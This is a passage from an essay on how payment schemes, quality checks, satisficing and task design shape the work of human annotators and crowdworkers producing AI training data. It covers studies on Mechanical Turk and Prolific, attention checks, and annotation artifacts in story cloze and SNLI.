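| Minutes per response | 4 | 1 |
| Responses per hour | 15 | 60 |
| Share rejected | 2% | 15% |
| Rejections per hour | 0.3 | 9 |
| Hourly income | $14.70 | $51.00 |

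The hasty annotator earns about three and a half times as much as the careful one. Reviewers would have to reject 75.5% of the hasty responses to make the two incomes equal.

Now add the risk of a ban. Let b be the chance that a rejection leads to a ban, and L the future income that the annotator would lose. The hourly value of each way of working is then

careful: 14.70 − 0.3bL
hasty: 51.00 − 9bL

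These are equal when bL is about $4.17. Careful work pays more only if each rejection costs the annotator more than that in expected future income, on top of the lost dollar. If one rejection in 100 leads to a ban, L must exceed $417, the earnings from about 28 hours of careful work. An annotator who could move to another project at $10 an hour would lose only $4.70 an hour through a ban, so they would need to expect about 89 more hours on this project for careful work to pay more. The threat of a ban is therefore weakest for short projects and for people who can easily find other work.

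Approval ratings strengthen this effect, because a low rating also shuts a worker out of other clients' tasks. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers what minimum rating clients could reasonably demand, and the median answer was 98%. At that minimum, the careful annotator in the example would barely qualify, and the hasty one, at 85%, would not. Some researchers recommend a 99% minimum, which would exclude both.

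### A company that checks only some of the work

In the example, reviewers caught a fixed share of poor work. In practice, a company chooses how much to inspect, and annotators respond to that choice. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. The company announces its terms, and the annotator then picks the level of commitment, θ, that serves them best.

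For preference labels, one version of the model has θ run from 0 to 1. With probability θ the annotator judges the two replies as a fully committed person would, and otherwise the annotator flips a coin. If committed people prefer the first reply with probability p*, then

P(annotator picks the first reply) = θp* + (1 − θ)/2.

For demonstrations, θ is the average quality of the annotator's replies, and individual replies vary around it.

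The company inspects n samples, estimates θ from them, and adds a bonus to the base pay if the estimate clears a pass mark. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike risk, and that each increase in commitment is harder for them than the last and worth less to the company. They also assume that annotators will refuse the job if they can do better elsewhere, and that they work the same way on inspected samples as on the rest. This last assumption is plausible only if annotators can't tell which samples will be inspected.

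If an annotator's commitment stayed at a fixed level above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially as n grew. But annotators adjust. The more samples the company inspects, the smaller the safety margin they need, so they can save effort by working closer to the mark. In the version for demonstrations, a little extra effort raises the expected bonus in proportion to

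√n · exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2),

where τ is the pass mark. This is a bell curve centred on τ, and it becomes taller and narrower as n increases. Well above the mark, extra effort earns the annotator almost nothing.

The company can still get the effort it wants by setting the pass mark slightly below that level. Some committed annotators will still fail by chance, so the company has to pay more to make up for that risk. Its loss, compared with being able to dictate effort, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of samples inspected. Liu and colleagues prove that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate. Inspecting 10,000 samples instead of 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 14. If the company instead scored each sample and paid according to the average, the loss would shrink as 1/n, so the same increase in inspections would cut it by a factor of 100, but the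 company would have less control over how hard annotators worked.

The model works less well when there is no correct answer. If committed people split evenly, p* is ½ and the first formula gives ½ for every value of θ, so a careful annotator's labels would look just like coin flips. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend gold questions with near-certain answers, so a company can check effort only on the easy comparisons and has to assume the same effort on the rest. The model also treats any disagreement with the common view as lack of commitment, so an annotator who sincerely prefers blunt advice looks careless.

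Liu and colleagues find suitable questions by taking the comparisons where an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. Such models are trained on earlier preference labels, so the method favours people who agree with earlier annotators.

In one experiment, 90 people on the research platform Prolific chose the safer of two replies in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 for getting both gold questions right. Half the group saw gold questions that looked like the other comparisons, and the other half saw gold questions containing an instruction such as "Please select Response 2". With the disguised questions, people who passed got 92.2% of the remaining comparisons right and people who failed got 81.1%. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions thus identified careful annotators somewhat better.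 The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone had the chance to earn it.

### Paying annotators to predict one another

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions without known answers. The rules score an annotator's answers against another annotator's, in a way meant to make honest effort worthwhile. Liu and colleagues trace these rules to Miller and colleagues (2005) and to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), among others.

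Simply paying for agreement would fail, because everyone could pick the first reply every time and agree perfectly. Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution, in simplified form, is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = (agreement on the same pair) − (agreement between answers to different pairs).

Suppose that the better reply comes first half the time and that honest annotators agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's training annotators did. Honest annotators then score 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 on average. Those who always pick the first reply score 1 − 1 = 0, and those who click at random score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. These scores can be calculated without knowing which reply is better.

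The weakness is that annotators can agree on something other than quality. If everyone picks the longer reply, and the longer reply comes first half the time, they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, more than twice the score for honest judgment. An annotator who chooses by length while the others judge honestly will probably score lower, because length is an imperfect guide to the others' choices. But if a whole group chose by length, no one could tell from the scores.

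Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind improve work. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 financial and social incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to their summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers without any special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and two schemes raised that by almost half an answer. One penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The other was the Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. However, the questions had correct answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about matters of taste.

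Agreement is even harder to measure in free text. Two people who each write five ideas for the career prompt may have none in common, and both lists may be good. A company would have to decide what counts as agreement, perhaps by counting shared words or asking a language model whether the lists make similar points. Either way, conventional advice is the most likely to match someone else's, so an annotator paid for agreement would earn more by leaving out a good idea that nobody else would think of.

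### Paying by the mark, the graph or the minute

The form of payment can change data even when hourly income stays the same. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) used a task from Planet Hunters, a citizen science project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, so volunteers mark dips in a graph of its brightness. They can easily miss a dip or mark one that isn't there. The researchers added artificial dips to some graphs so they could check the answers.

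In one experiment, 356 Mechanical Turk workers were randomly assigned to earn about two cents per mark, three cents per graph or eight cents per minute, regardless of accuracy. Volunteers had marked the same graphs earlier.

| | Paid per mark | Paid per graph | Paid per minute | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly income | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 | none |
| Seconds per graph | 28 | 21 | 35 | not comparable |
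| Marks per graph | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Marks that were correct | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Dips found | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 51.8% |

Workers paid per mark made about 40% more marks than workers paid per minute, and more of their marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that on an ambiguous task, people who earn by the mark may subconsciously see more to mark, so the extra marks need not have been cheating. Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid per minute were the most accurate but were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the others.

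Because Mao and colleagues assigned the payment schemes at random, the differences between the paid groups are good evidence about the effect of pay. The comparison with volunteers is weaker evidence because the volunteers included dedicated amateur astronomers and used a different interface and tutorial. Overall, the paid workers did about as well as the volunteers, but the volunteers did better on the hardest graphs.

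Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, found a much larger gap. They compared 115 paid workers from Prolific with unpaid visitors to a publicly editable spreadsheet of computer science professors that they run. The visitors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate for information that was hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate for information that required expertise. But the researchers told the paid workers to add a missing professor from a particular university, whereas visitors could correct whatever they knew about. The visitors' advantage may come largely from that freedom and their familiarity with the field, rather than from being unpaid.

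### The amount of pay

In 2009 Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. However, paying for a completed batch of tasks produced better work, at lower cost, than paying for each task. Dušek and colleagues cited Mason and Watts as a reason not to raise the E2E dataset's two-cent pay rate.

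Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They had 1,000 workers proofread articles that each contained 20 inserted spelling mistakes. The base pay was $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some got the extra $1 unconditionally, and some got nothing extra. Either extra dollar led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes on average, but the conditional one cost less because not everyone earned it.

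In the experiment, Ho and colleagues told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base pay. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without. Ordinary workers apparently assume that the client may reject poor work, even when the task description doesn't mention it, and put in extra effort to be safe. That would also explain why an unconditional dollar helped, because workers with more to lose have more reason to avoid rejection.

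Ho and colleagues use this to reconcile the conflicting studies. In their view, workers in earlier experiments either had easy tasks, which they did well even for low pay, or had instructions that told them how much work was enough. The size of the bonus matters too. Some bonuses in Shaw, Horton and Chen's study were only $0.03 on top of $0.30, perhaps too little to be worth the effort. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself, but even their smallest bonus was four times the base pay. Raising or lowering the bonus between two tasks did change effort and quality, which fits Mason and Watts's idea that people judge pay against what they have just earned.

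Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. Writing a reply to the career prompt probably meets that condition up to a point. But taking more care over advice might lead someone to write a shorter reply or ask a question, and a reviewer wouldn't necessarily score either higher, as they would if a proofreader found more mistakes. More effort could also make the text less like how people normally write, and none of these experiments measured naturalness.

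People who use a dataset often can't tell what its contributors had an incentive to do. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of how people make decisions with AI, all with crowdworkers as the decision-makers. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, but most gave no reason for the amount.

### Annotators' own accounts

Huang and colleagues surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and kept 148 of the 207 responses after discarding spam and incomplete ones. Of these respondents, 73% said a bonus made them try harder, and 49% said higher pay did. Some said a bonus motivates them only if they trust the client to pay it. The median respondent would accept no less than $12 an hour. An earlier study that Huang and colleagues cite put median earnings on the platform at $1.77 an hour.

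These workers also explain why paying far above the usual rate can backfire. Well-paid tasks run out quickly, so high rates "cause rushing in order to complete as many as possible", as one worker put it. Workers might prefer to go slowly, but if they do, others will take the remaining tasks. A client could avoid this problem by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each person.

Setting a minimum time for a task seems to achieve little. Of the workers surveyed, 41.5% said that they fill the extra time on such tasks with other things. A worker on Reddit described finishing a survey that warned "speeders" would be rejected, then making lunch and checking text messages before submitting it. Timing data of the kind that the E2E researchers relied on may therefore reflect how long workers waited rather than how long they spent thinking. In the same survey of workers, 22.4% said that a client had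 unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

Fear of having their work rejected can also stop careful people from contributing. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, many workers quit because they weren't sure they were marking the graphs correctly. One said they would have continued but "did not want my HIT to be rejected" (a HIT is a task on Mechanical Turk). On an ambiguous task, this could leave the dataset with a larger share of work from people who don't worry about being wrong.

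Conditions are similar in some managed work. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 American data workers that the union's Alphabet branch conducted with the advocacy group TechEquity. The workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would average about $11.76 an hour.

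More than half of respondents whose tasks had time estimates felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The organisations behind the survey campaign for these workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Still, a worker who doesn't understand a task and has too little time for it will probably give a plausible answer and move on, whatever the hourly rate.

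### Does pay drive out interest?

Santy and colleagues argue that setting better rates would not fix the underlying problem with paid data. In their account, people begin with some interest in a task, but payment gradually replaces it, an effect economists call crowding out. As interest fades, platforms offer more money and tighten their controls, and contributors respond by looking for shortcuts, including AI.

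The classic evidence is an experiment by Lepper and colleagues (1973) with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise, and some got none. Afterwards, the children who had expected a reward spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others. Their drawings were also rated slightly lower. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who has drawn for a prize concludes that the prize was their reason for drawing. Another is that rewards make an activity feel like an obligation.

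Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave students 50 questions from IQ tests and paid some of the students for correct answers. A very small payment produced worse results than no payment, but a larger one produced better results.

Both experiments started with people who were willing to do the task for nothing, as Planet Hunters volunteers are. Paying those volunteers a few cents a graph might well backfire. But most annotators would never have seen the task without the pay, so for them the relevant choice is between low pay and higher pay. The evidence suggests that paying them more can help. Gneezy and Rustichini's larger payment improved performance, and Ho and colleagues' workers did better for an extra dollar. Mason and Watts found that higher pay neither improved nor reduced quality.

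Santy and colleagues accept that higher pay can increase effort, but their claim is about long-term effects, which experiments lasting a few minutes can't test. The part of their claim about control fits annotators best. Workers who wait out a timer are responding to a rule that uses time as proof of thought, and paying them more wouldn't change that.

People can also be paid for a task and still be interested in it. When Wallace and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical tasks, pay mattered most to the Prolific workers, while visitors cared most about whether a task seemed interesting, ethical or useful to others. But the most accurate contributors in both groups favoured interesting tasks and tasks that helped people. Annotators often know too little about a task to judge whether it is interesting or helps people. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 69% of workers said that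 knowing the purpose of a confusing question would have helped them answer it, and Katya, the former journalist who wrote prompts and checklists through Mercor, never learned what the data was for.

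## Satisficing, or doing just enough for the work to be accepted

An annotator who doesn't know what a task is for still has to decide when a reply is finished. Many probably do what psychologists call satisficing, which means they stop when the reply is good enough to be accepted, even if they could write a much better one.

### From Simon to Krosnick

The American social scientist Herbert Simon brought the idea of satisficing into psychology in 1956. He argued that people and animals settle for an option that meets their needs because they can't gather the information or do the calculations needed to find the best one. Economists had generally assumed that people choose the best option. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described two ways to make a decision manageable. A decision-maker can simplify the problem until the best solution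 is easy to compute, or keep more of the real detail and accept a solution that is good enough. An annotator who always picks the longer of two replies is simplifying the problem, while one who reads both and takes whichever first seems fine is accepting a good enough solution.

Stopping early is often sensible. Suppose ideas come to an annotator in random order, with quality equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the annotator writes down the first one above some bar a. On average, the annotator considers 1/(1 − a) ideas and writes down one with a quality of (1 + a)/2. Raising the bar from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore increases the average number of ideas considered from two to ten, but raises the average quality only from 0.75 to 0.95. A friend giving advice also stops early, but sets the bar by what the other person seems to need, while an annotator has a reason to set it by what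 a reviewer will accept.

In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied the idea to surveys, where people get little in return for a good deal of mental effort. Krosnick (1991) developed it into a fuller theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys*. To answer a question well, people have to understand it, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgment, and express that judgment as an answer. Weak satisficing means searching or combining carelessly, while strong satisficing means skipping both steps and giving an answer that merely looks reasonable.

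The theory predicts more satisficing when a task is difficult, and less when people are able and motivated. In rough shorthand,

satisficing ∝ difficulty / (ability × motivation).

These quantities have no units, so nobody can calculate much with the formula. But it implies that the same annotator may take care over one prompt and satisfice on the next if it is harder or comes at the end of a long shift. Besides pay, interest in the subject and a belief that the answer matters should also motivate annotators.

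### Signs in ratings and in writing

Krosnick lists six signs of satisficing in surveys. In weak satisficing, people choose the first option that seems reasonable or agree with whatever statement they are shown. In strong satisficing, they endorse the status quo, give everything the same rating, say "don't know", or choose at random. An annotator comparing chatbot replies might confirm a model's suggested score, give every reply 5 out of 7, or press a button marked "about the same".

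None of these habits proves satisficing, since every reply may really deserve a 5. But the people who show them are often the ones the theory predicts. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* used nine experiments in three household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were most likely to choose "no opinion" options. Some of them may really have had no opinion.

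Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analyzed answers from the 1980 General Social Survey, which asked a third of its 1,468 American adult respondents to rate the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. As expected, people with less education varied their ratings less. But parents varied theirs no more than people without children, although the topic presumably mattered more to them. Caring about a subject may therefore protect against satisficing less than the theory suggests.

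The uniform ratings also affected the correlations between qualities. In earlier surveys that made people rank the qualities, those who valued conformity in children tended to value self-direction less. In the ratings, the correlation between the two values was only −0.12, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed the people whose ratings varied least. Someone who rates everything highly makes any two qualities seem to go together. Ranking has the opposite bias, because moving one quality up pushes another down. Agreement with the rankings therefore doesn't prove that the stronger correlation is the true one.

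The same thing could happen if annotators scored replies for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness on a single screen. Hurried annotators would make the three qualities look more alike than they are, and the developer might conclude that one score was enough. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, which randomly assigned students and paid respondents to survey formats of differing difficulty, warns that satisficing can also raise the statistics researchers use as evidence of good data.

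Krosnick's list covers questions with fixed options. In written replies, weak satisficing would probably mean writing the first few ideas that come to mind, often in the prompt's own words. Strong satisficing might mean giving a stock answer that barely fits the prompt. The crowdworkers who repeated half of the meaningful words in their MultiWOZ briefs may have been satisficing, although the briefs also made copying easy.

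### One prompt, six annotators

The table gives invented replies to InstructGPT's career prompt, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

| Annotator | Reply |
|---|---|
| Tries to give the best advice | "1. Write down the last three days at work that you enjoyed, and what you were doing. 2. Find a colleague who likes the task you dread, and offer to swap…" |
| Satisfices weakly | "1. Set new goals. 2. Take a course. 3. Find a mentor. 4. Take a break. 5. Talk to your boss." |
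| Satisfices strongly | "1. Stay positive. 2. Sleep well. 3. Exercise. 4. Drink water. 5. Believe in yourself." (Reused from a prompt about stress.) |
| Lacks the ability | Five detailed tips for writing a CV, because the annotator thought the person wanted a new career |
| Commits fraud | A polished list copied from a careers website and submitted as original |
| Tries to please the company | "It's completely understandable to feel this way! 1. Reflect on your core values… Everyone's situation is different, so consider speaking to a qualified career coach." |

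The annotator who misread the prompt may have worked the longest. That annotator needs clearer instructions, while more pay or time might improve the weak satisficer's list. Misunderstanding and low effort can also occur together. In Huang and colleagues' survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 31.6% said that how hard a task is to understand affects how much effort they put into it.

The weak satisficer's list is not fraud, because it involves no deception. An annotator who submits AI-written text may be satisficing, committing fraud, or both, depending on the rules. People also give false answers for reasons unrelated to effort or money. In the same survey, 79.6% of workers said they would answer untruthfully if they felt a question violated their privacy.

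You can't always tell the cause from the replies alone. Someone who sincerely prefers short advice could think for ten minutes and still write the weak satisficer's list, and the copied list may be the best of the six.

### Trying hard to give the researcher what they want

The annotator who wrote "It's completely understandable to feel this way!" may have spent twenty minutes working out what the company wanted. The psychiatrist Martin Orne described this kind of behaviour among volunteers in experiments. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants can infer what an experiment is meant to show. These include rumours about the study, the way the researcher recruits and speaks to people, and the procedure itself. For example, if a researcher gives the same test before and after a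 treatment, participants will guess that their answers should change.

Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up waiting for them to stop. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They still tended to continue for hours, and afterwards said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they show people doing careful work with no apparent value, which is close to the opposite of satisficing.

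Orne thought participants wanted to be "good subjects" who helped science, and that this wish affected them mostly without their noticing. When the researcher's expectations were too obvious, some overcorrected in an effort to be honest. Annotators probably have less reason to overcorrect, because pleasing the client is their job.

Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish the cues from their effects on behavior, which they call demand effects. A company's written instructions are open requests, and an annotator who follows them is doing the job. The cues that matter here are implicit ones, which annotators may pick up from sample replies that all begin with sympathy or from the kind of work reviewers have praised. Withholding a project's purpose doesn't remove these cues. Orne argued that people who know a task has some purpose will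 always form a theory about it.

Satisficing and demand effects therefore need different remedies. A larger bonus or a stricter reviewer may reduce satisficing but also give annotators more reason to guess what the company wants.

### How attention checks work

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced a test to detect participants who don't read instructions. Participants see a question about sports below a long paragraph, which tells them to ignore the question and click on the title instead. Anyone who ticks a sport has probably not read the paragraph.

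The researchers first tried a paper version, which asked people to write "I read the instructions" on the page. Among 336 Stanford students interested in studying psychology, 17.5% failed. The failure rate was 28.7% among 87 people with no such interest, and 14.0% among 57 similarly uninterested students who filled in the forms under supervision. This fits the idea that motivation reduces satisficing, but the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. Unlike the supervised group, the unsupervised group with no interest in psychology included high school students.

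Next, 213 people at New York University answered two standard psychology questions online and then took the check, which 46% failed. One question asked how much they would pay for a cold soda at the beach. Half read that it came from a fancy resort and half from a run-down grocery store. People who passed the check would pay an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. For people who failed, the averages were $2.43 and $3.05, a difference that could be due to chance because their answers varied widely. With everyone included, the effect of the resort disappeared. However, the difference in the effect between people who passed and people who failed was not statistically significant, so the contrast is less certain than the averages suggest.

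Oppenheimer and colleagues then tested whether the people who failed the check simply didn't care where their soda came from. They gave another 144 people the check before the soda question and made those who failed repeat it until they passed. The fifty who failed at first were then willing to pay $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. This supports treating satisficing as something people do in certain conditions rather than as a trait of certain people.

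The second experiment had no group that failed the check and continued without repeating it, so it doesn't prove that the repetition made the difference. Hauser and colleagues (2016) give some reason to doubt that it did. They placed a check before or after survey questions whose answers are known to depend on context, and the context effects were the same size either way. Earlier experiments, however, had found that people approach reasoning tasks differently after seeing a check.

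Asking people how hard they tried is a poor substitute for a check. In the first online experiment, participants who failed the check finished in 153 seconds, compared with 191 for those who passed, yet the two groups rated their motivation almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.6 out of 9.

Shorter checks detect more extreme inattention. Kung and colleagues (2018) distinguish long checks from "instructed-response items", which tell people which answer to select. Oppenheimer and colleagues tried a similar check, in which two sentences told people to click a small blue circle instead of the rating scale below. About 7% of more than 1,000 students clicked the scale anyway, although there was no question to answer.

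### Are crowdworkers more careful than students?

Studies have differed on whether people who do surveys for small sums are less attentive than students. In 2013, Goodman, Cryder and Cheema reported that Mechanical Turk workers paid less attention to experimental materials. In 2016, Hauser and Schwarz reported three online studies in which such workers passed instructional checks more often than college students did.

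The quality of responses also depends on the platform. In 2021 Peer and colleagues compared several sources of online participants and found large differences in attention, comprehension and honesty. Prolific did well, and Mechanical Turk did badly even when the researchers admitted only workers with good approval ratings. Some of the researchers worked for Prolific, which is a reason for caution. The many unusable responses that Huang and colleagues discarded also came from Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings of at least 97%.

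Workers' better results on attention checks could come from practice. Someone who has completed hundreds of surveys has seen many hidden instructions and may scan each page for them. Workers may also have more to lose than students if they fail a check.

Hauser and Schwarz anticipated part of this objection by using unfamiliar checks in two of their studies. A tiny change in a question's wording also affected the workers' answers more than the students'. People who were only looking for traps would probably have missed the change. I think the most likely explanation is that many experienced workers do read more carefully, partly because a client can reject their work.

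That is reassuring for tasks where one overlooked word changes the answer. It is much less reassuring for the career prompt, because hardly anyone will misread a one-line instruction. Most of the effort there goes into thinking of ideas, and a client is unlikely to reject a list for being ordinary.

### When an objection means more work

A better way to detect satisficing is to make one answer take more work than another and see whether people avoid it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,784 annotators from Prolific. Each annotator saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

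They randomly varied three things. Half the annotators had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half the annotators and all right for the rest. Only the other seven tables, four of them with errors, counted towards the results.

Annotators who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's mistakes, which is consistent with avoiding work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the annotators' characteristics and the time they took.

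Beck and colleagues interpret the drop in rejections as annotators saving effort. That is a natural explanation for the missed mistakes, but the drop may also have had another cause. To type a correction, an annotator has to find the right figure in the table, and may then discover that the AI was right. Requiring corrections could have discouraged some annotators from objecting and made others check more carefully.

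The bonus made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that annotators were already doing their best, and note that many spent longer on each screen than expected. They acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. An annotator with a one-in-ten chance of getting it would earn an average of 7.5p from it, about 4% of the base pay, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger or more certain reward would help.

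It is hard to tell whether annotators missed errors because they couldn't recognize them or because they were satisficing. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of cases where the AI had taken the figure for the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many probably didn't understand the rules. But the rules were at the bottom of every screen, and checking a figure against them took the most effort, so annotators who were satisficing would also have missed these errors most often.

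Trust is another possible cause. Annotators with a favourable view of AI missed more of its mistakes, perhaps because they sincerely believed its answers. The AI's performance on the first three tables didn't noticeably affect later judgments.

Beck and colleagues recommend having some annotators judge the AI's output and others correct it, so that nobody makes extra work for themselves by finding fault with the output. The same reasoning applies to chatbot projects in which annotators must rewrite any reply they mark as poor. The experiment didn't involve open-ended writing, though, and had no group working without AI suggestions. With only ten tables, it was also too short to show much about fatigue.

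### What checks miss in open-ended writing

An attention check is useful only if people who fail it also skip other instructions, and if skipping those instructions makes their work worse. For this reason, Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend making the check resemble the rest of the survey. Such a check is hard to write for the career prompt because the prompt has no correct answer to test against, and an annotator can follow every instruction and still write down the first five ideas that come to mind.

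Open-ended writing makes strong satisficing easier to see. Huang and colleagues found that requiring written answers was the best way to spot spam that might go unnoticed among ratings, although they expect this to become harder as AI-written text improves. They also point to a screening method in which workers complete a qualifying task and then a longer endurance task, which would catch people who write well only at the start. Neither method shows whether an acceptable reply is the writer's best. An annotator who tries to please the company would pass all of these tests, probably with a better score than one who gives the best advice.

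A developer could look for weak satisficing by asking a random half of the annotators for ten ideas instead of five and having them mark their best five. If people who wanted career advice consistently preferred those five to the five that the other annotators wrote, the usual task was probably letting annotators stop too soon. The judges would have to be people who wanted the advice, because reviewers used to the company's guidelines might choose whichever list sounded more like the examples.

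## Annotation artifacts left by instructions and task format

An annotation artifact is a regular pattern in a dataset that comes from how people collected the data rather than from what the data should represent. Satisficing causes some artifacts, because annotators in a hurry fall back on a few formulas. Others arise when annotators have to write something that people never write in ordinary life, such as a deliberately wrong ending to a stranger's story. Even annotators who follow such instructions perfectly will write differently from usual, many of them in the same way.

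### Right and wrong endings to a story

The story cloze task is a test of common sense in which software has to choose the sensible ending to a four-sentence story from two options. Its designers took five-sentence stories by Mechanical Turk workers, showed the first four sentences to another worker, and had that worker write a sensible ending and a wrong one. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wants her to like him. The original writer finished with "She feels flattered and asks John on a date." The second worker's sensible ending was "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance," and the wrong one was "John was happy about being rejected."

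In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) compared the three kinds of ending. Original endings averaged 11 words, sensible new ones 8.75 and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". Exclamation marks were a strong sign of an original ending, perhaps because people are more enthusiastic about their own stories than about a stranger's.

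The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell the endings apart. Its features were the number of words, every four-character string, and sequences of up to five words in which a part-of-speech tag replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. It had no access to the first four sentences, so it couldn't check whether an ending fitted the story. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

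| Endings compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensible and wrong | 64.5% |
| Original and sensible | 68.5% |
| Original and wrong | 75.6% |

When the classifier had to choose between the two new endings for the same story, as in the actual test, its accuracy was 72.4%. People score 100% on this test, and the best system at the time scored about two points higher than the classifier. The designers had tried to prevent the classifier's kind of success by having the same worker write both endings and by checking that nine simple methods scored close to chance.

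Because the same person wrote both endings in each pair, differences in workers' ability or diligence can't explain why sensible and wrong endings differ. The comparison with original endings is less controlled, since different people wrote those, and other workers had screened the new endings for coherence. The classifier also used some content rather than only style, because four-character strings can capture parts of words like "hates". But the assignment probably caused that difference too, if workers often made an ending wrong by making it unpleasant.

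Schwartz and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different state of mind, a little like lying, since deceptive writing also tends to have shorter sentences and fewer pronouns. Their classifier scored only 53.2% on COPA, another test of common sense, whose writers had instructions to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Simple style instructions may therefore remove some artifacts, although COPA is a much smaller dataset, which makes patterns harder to learn.

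### Words that give away the answer

Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate. Given the first sentence, called the premise, the second may be definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowdworkers captions of Flickr photos and had them write one sentence of each kind for each caption.

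One caption reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker who needs a contradiction could invent a different scene, but denying something in the caption is easier. The worker in this case wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Another might have written "Nobody is on the loading dock," which would also have followed the instructions.

Now take the caption away. Logically, "Nobody is on the loading dock" could be true or false. But the captions mostly describe people or animals doing things, so a worker who needs a true sentence will rarely start with "Nobody". If a dataset has equal numbers of the three labels, the chance that a sentence containing the word w is a contradiction is

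P(w | contradiction) / [P(w | contradiction) + P(w | entailment) + P(w | neutral)].

Suppose a word appears in 3% of contradictions and in 0.3% of each of the other two kinds. A sentence with that word is a contradiction 83% of the time, although 97% of contradictions don't contain it. The pattern exists only in the collection as a whole, so no single sentence is defective.

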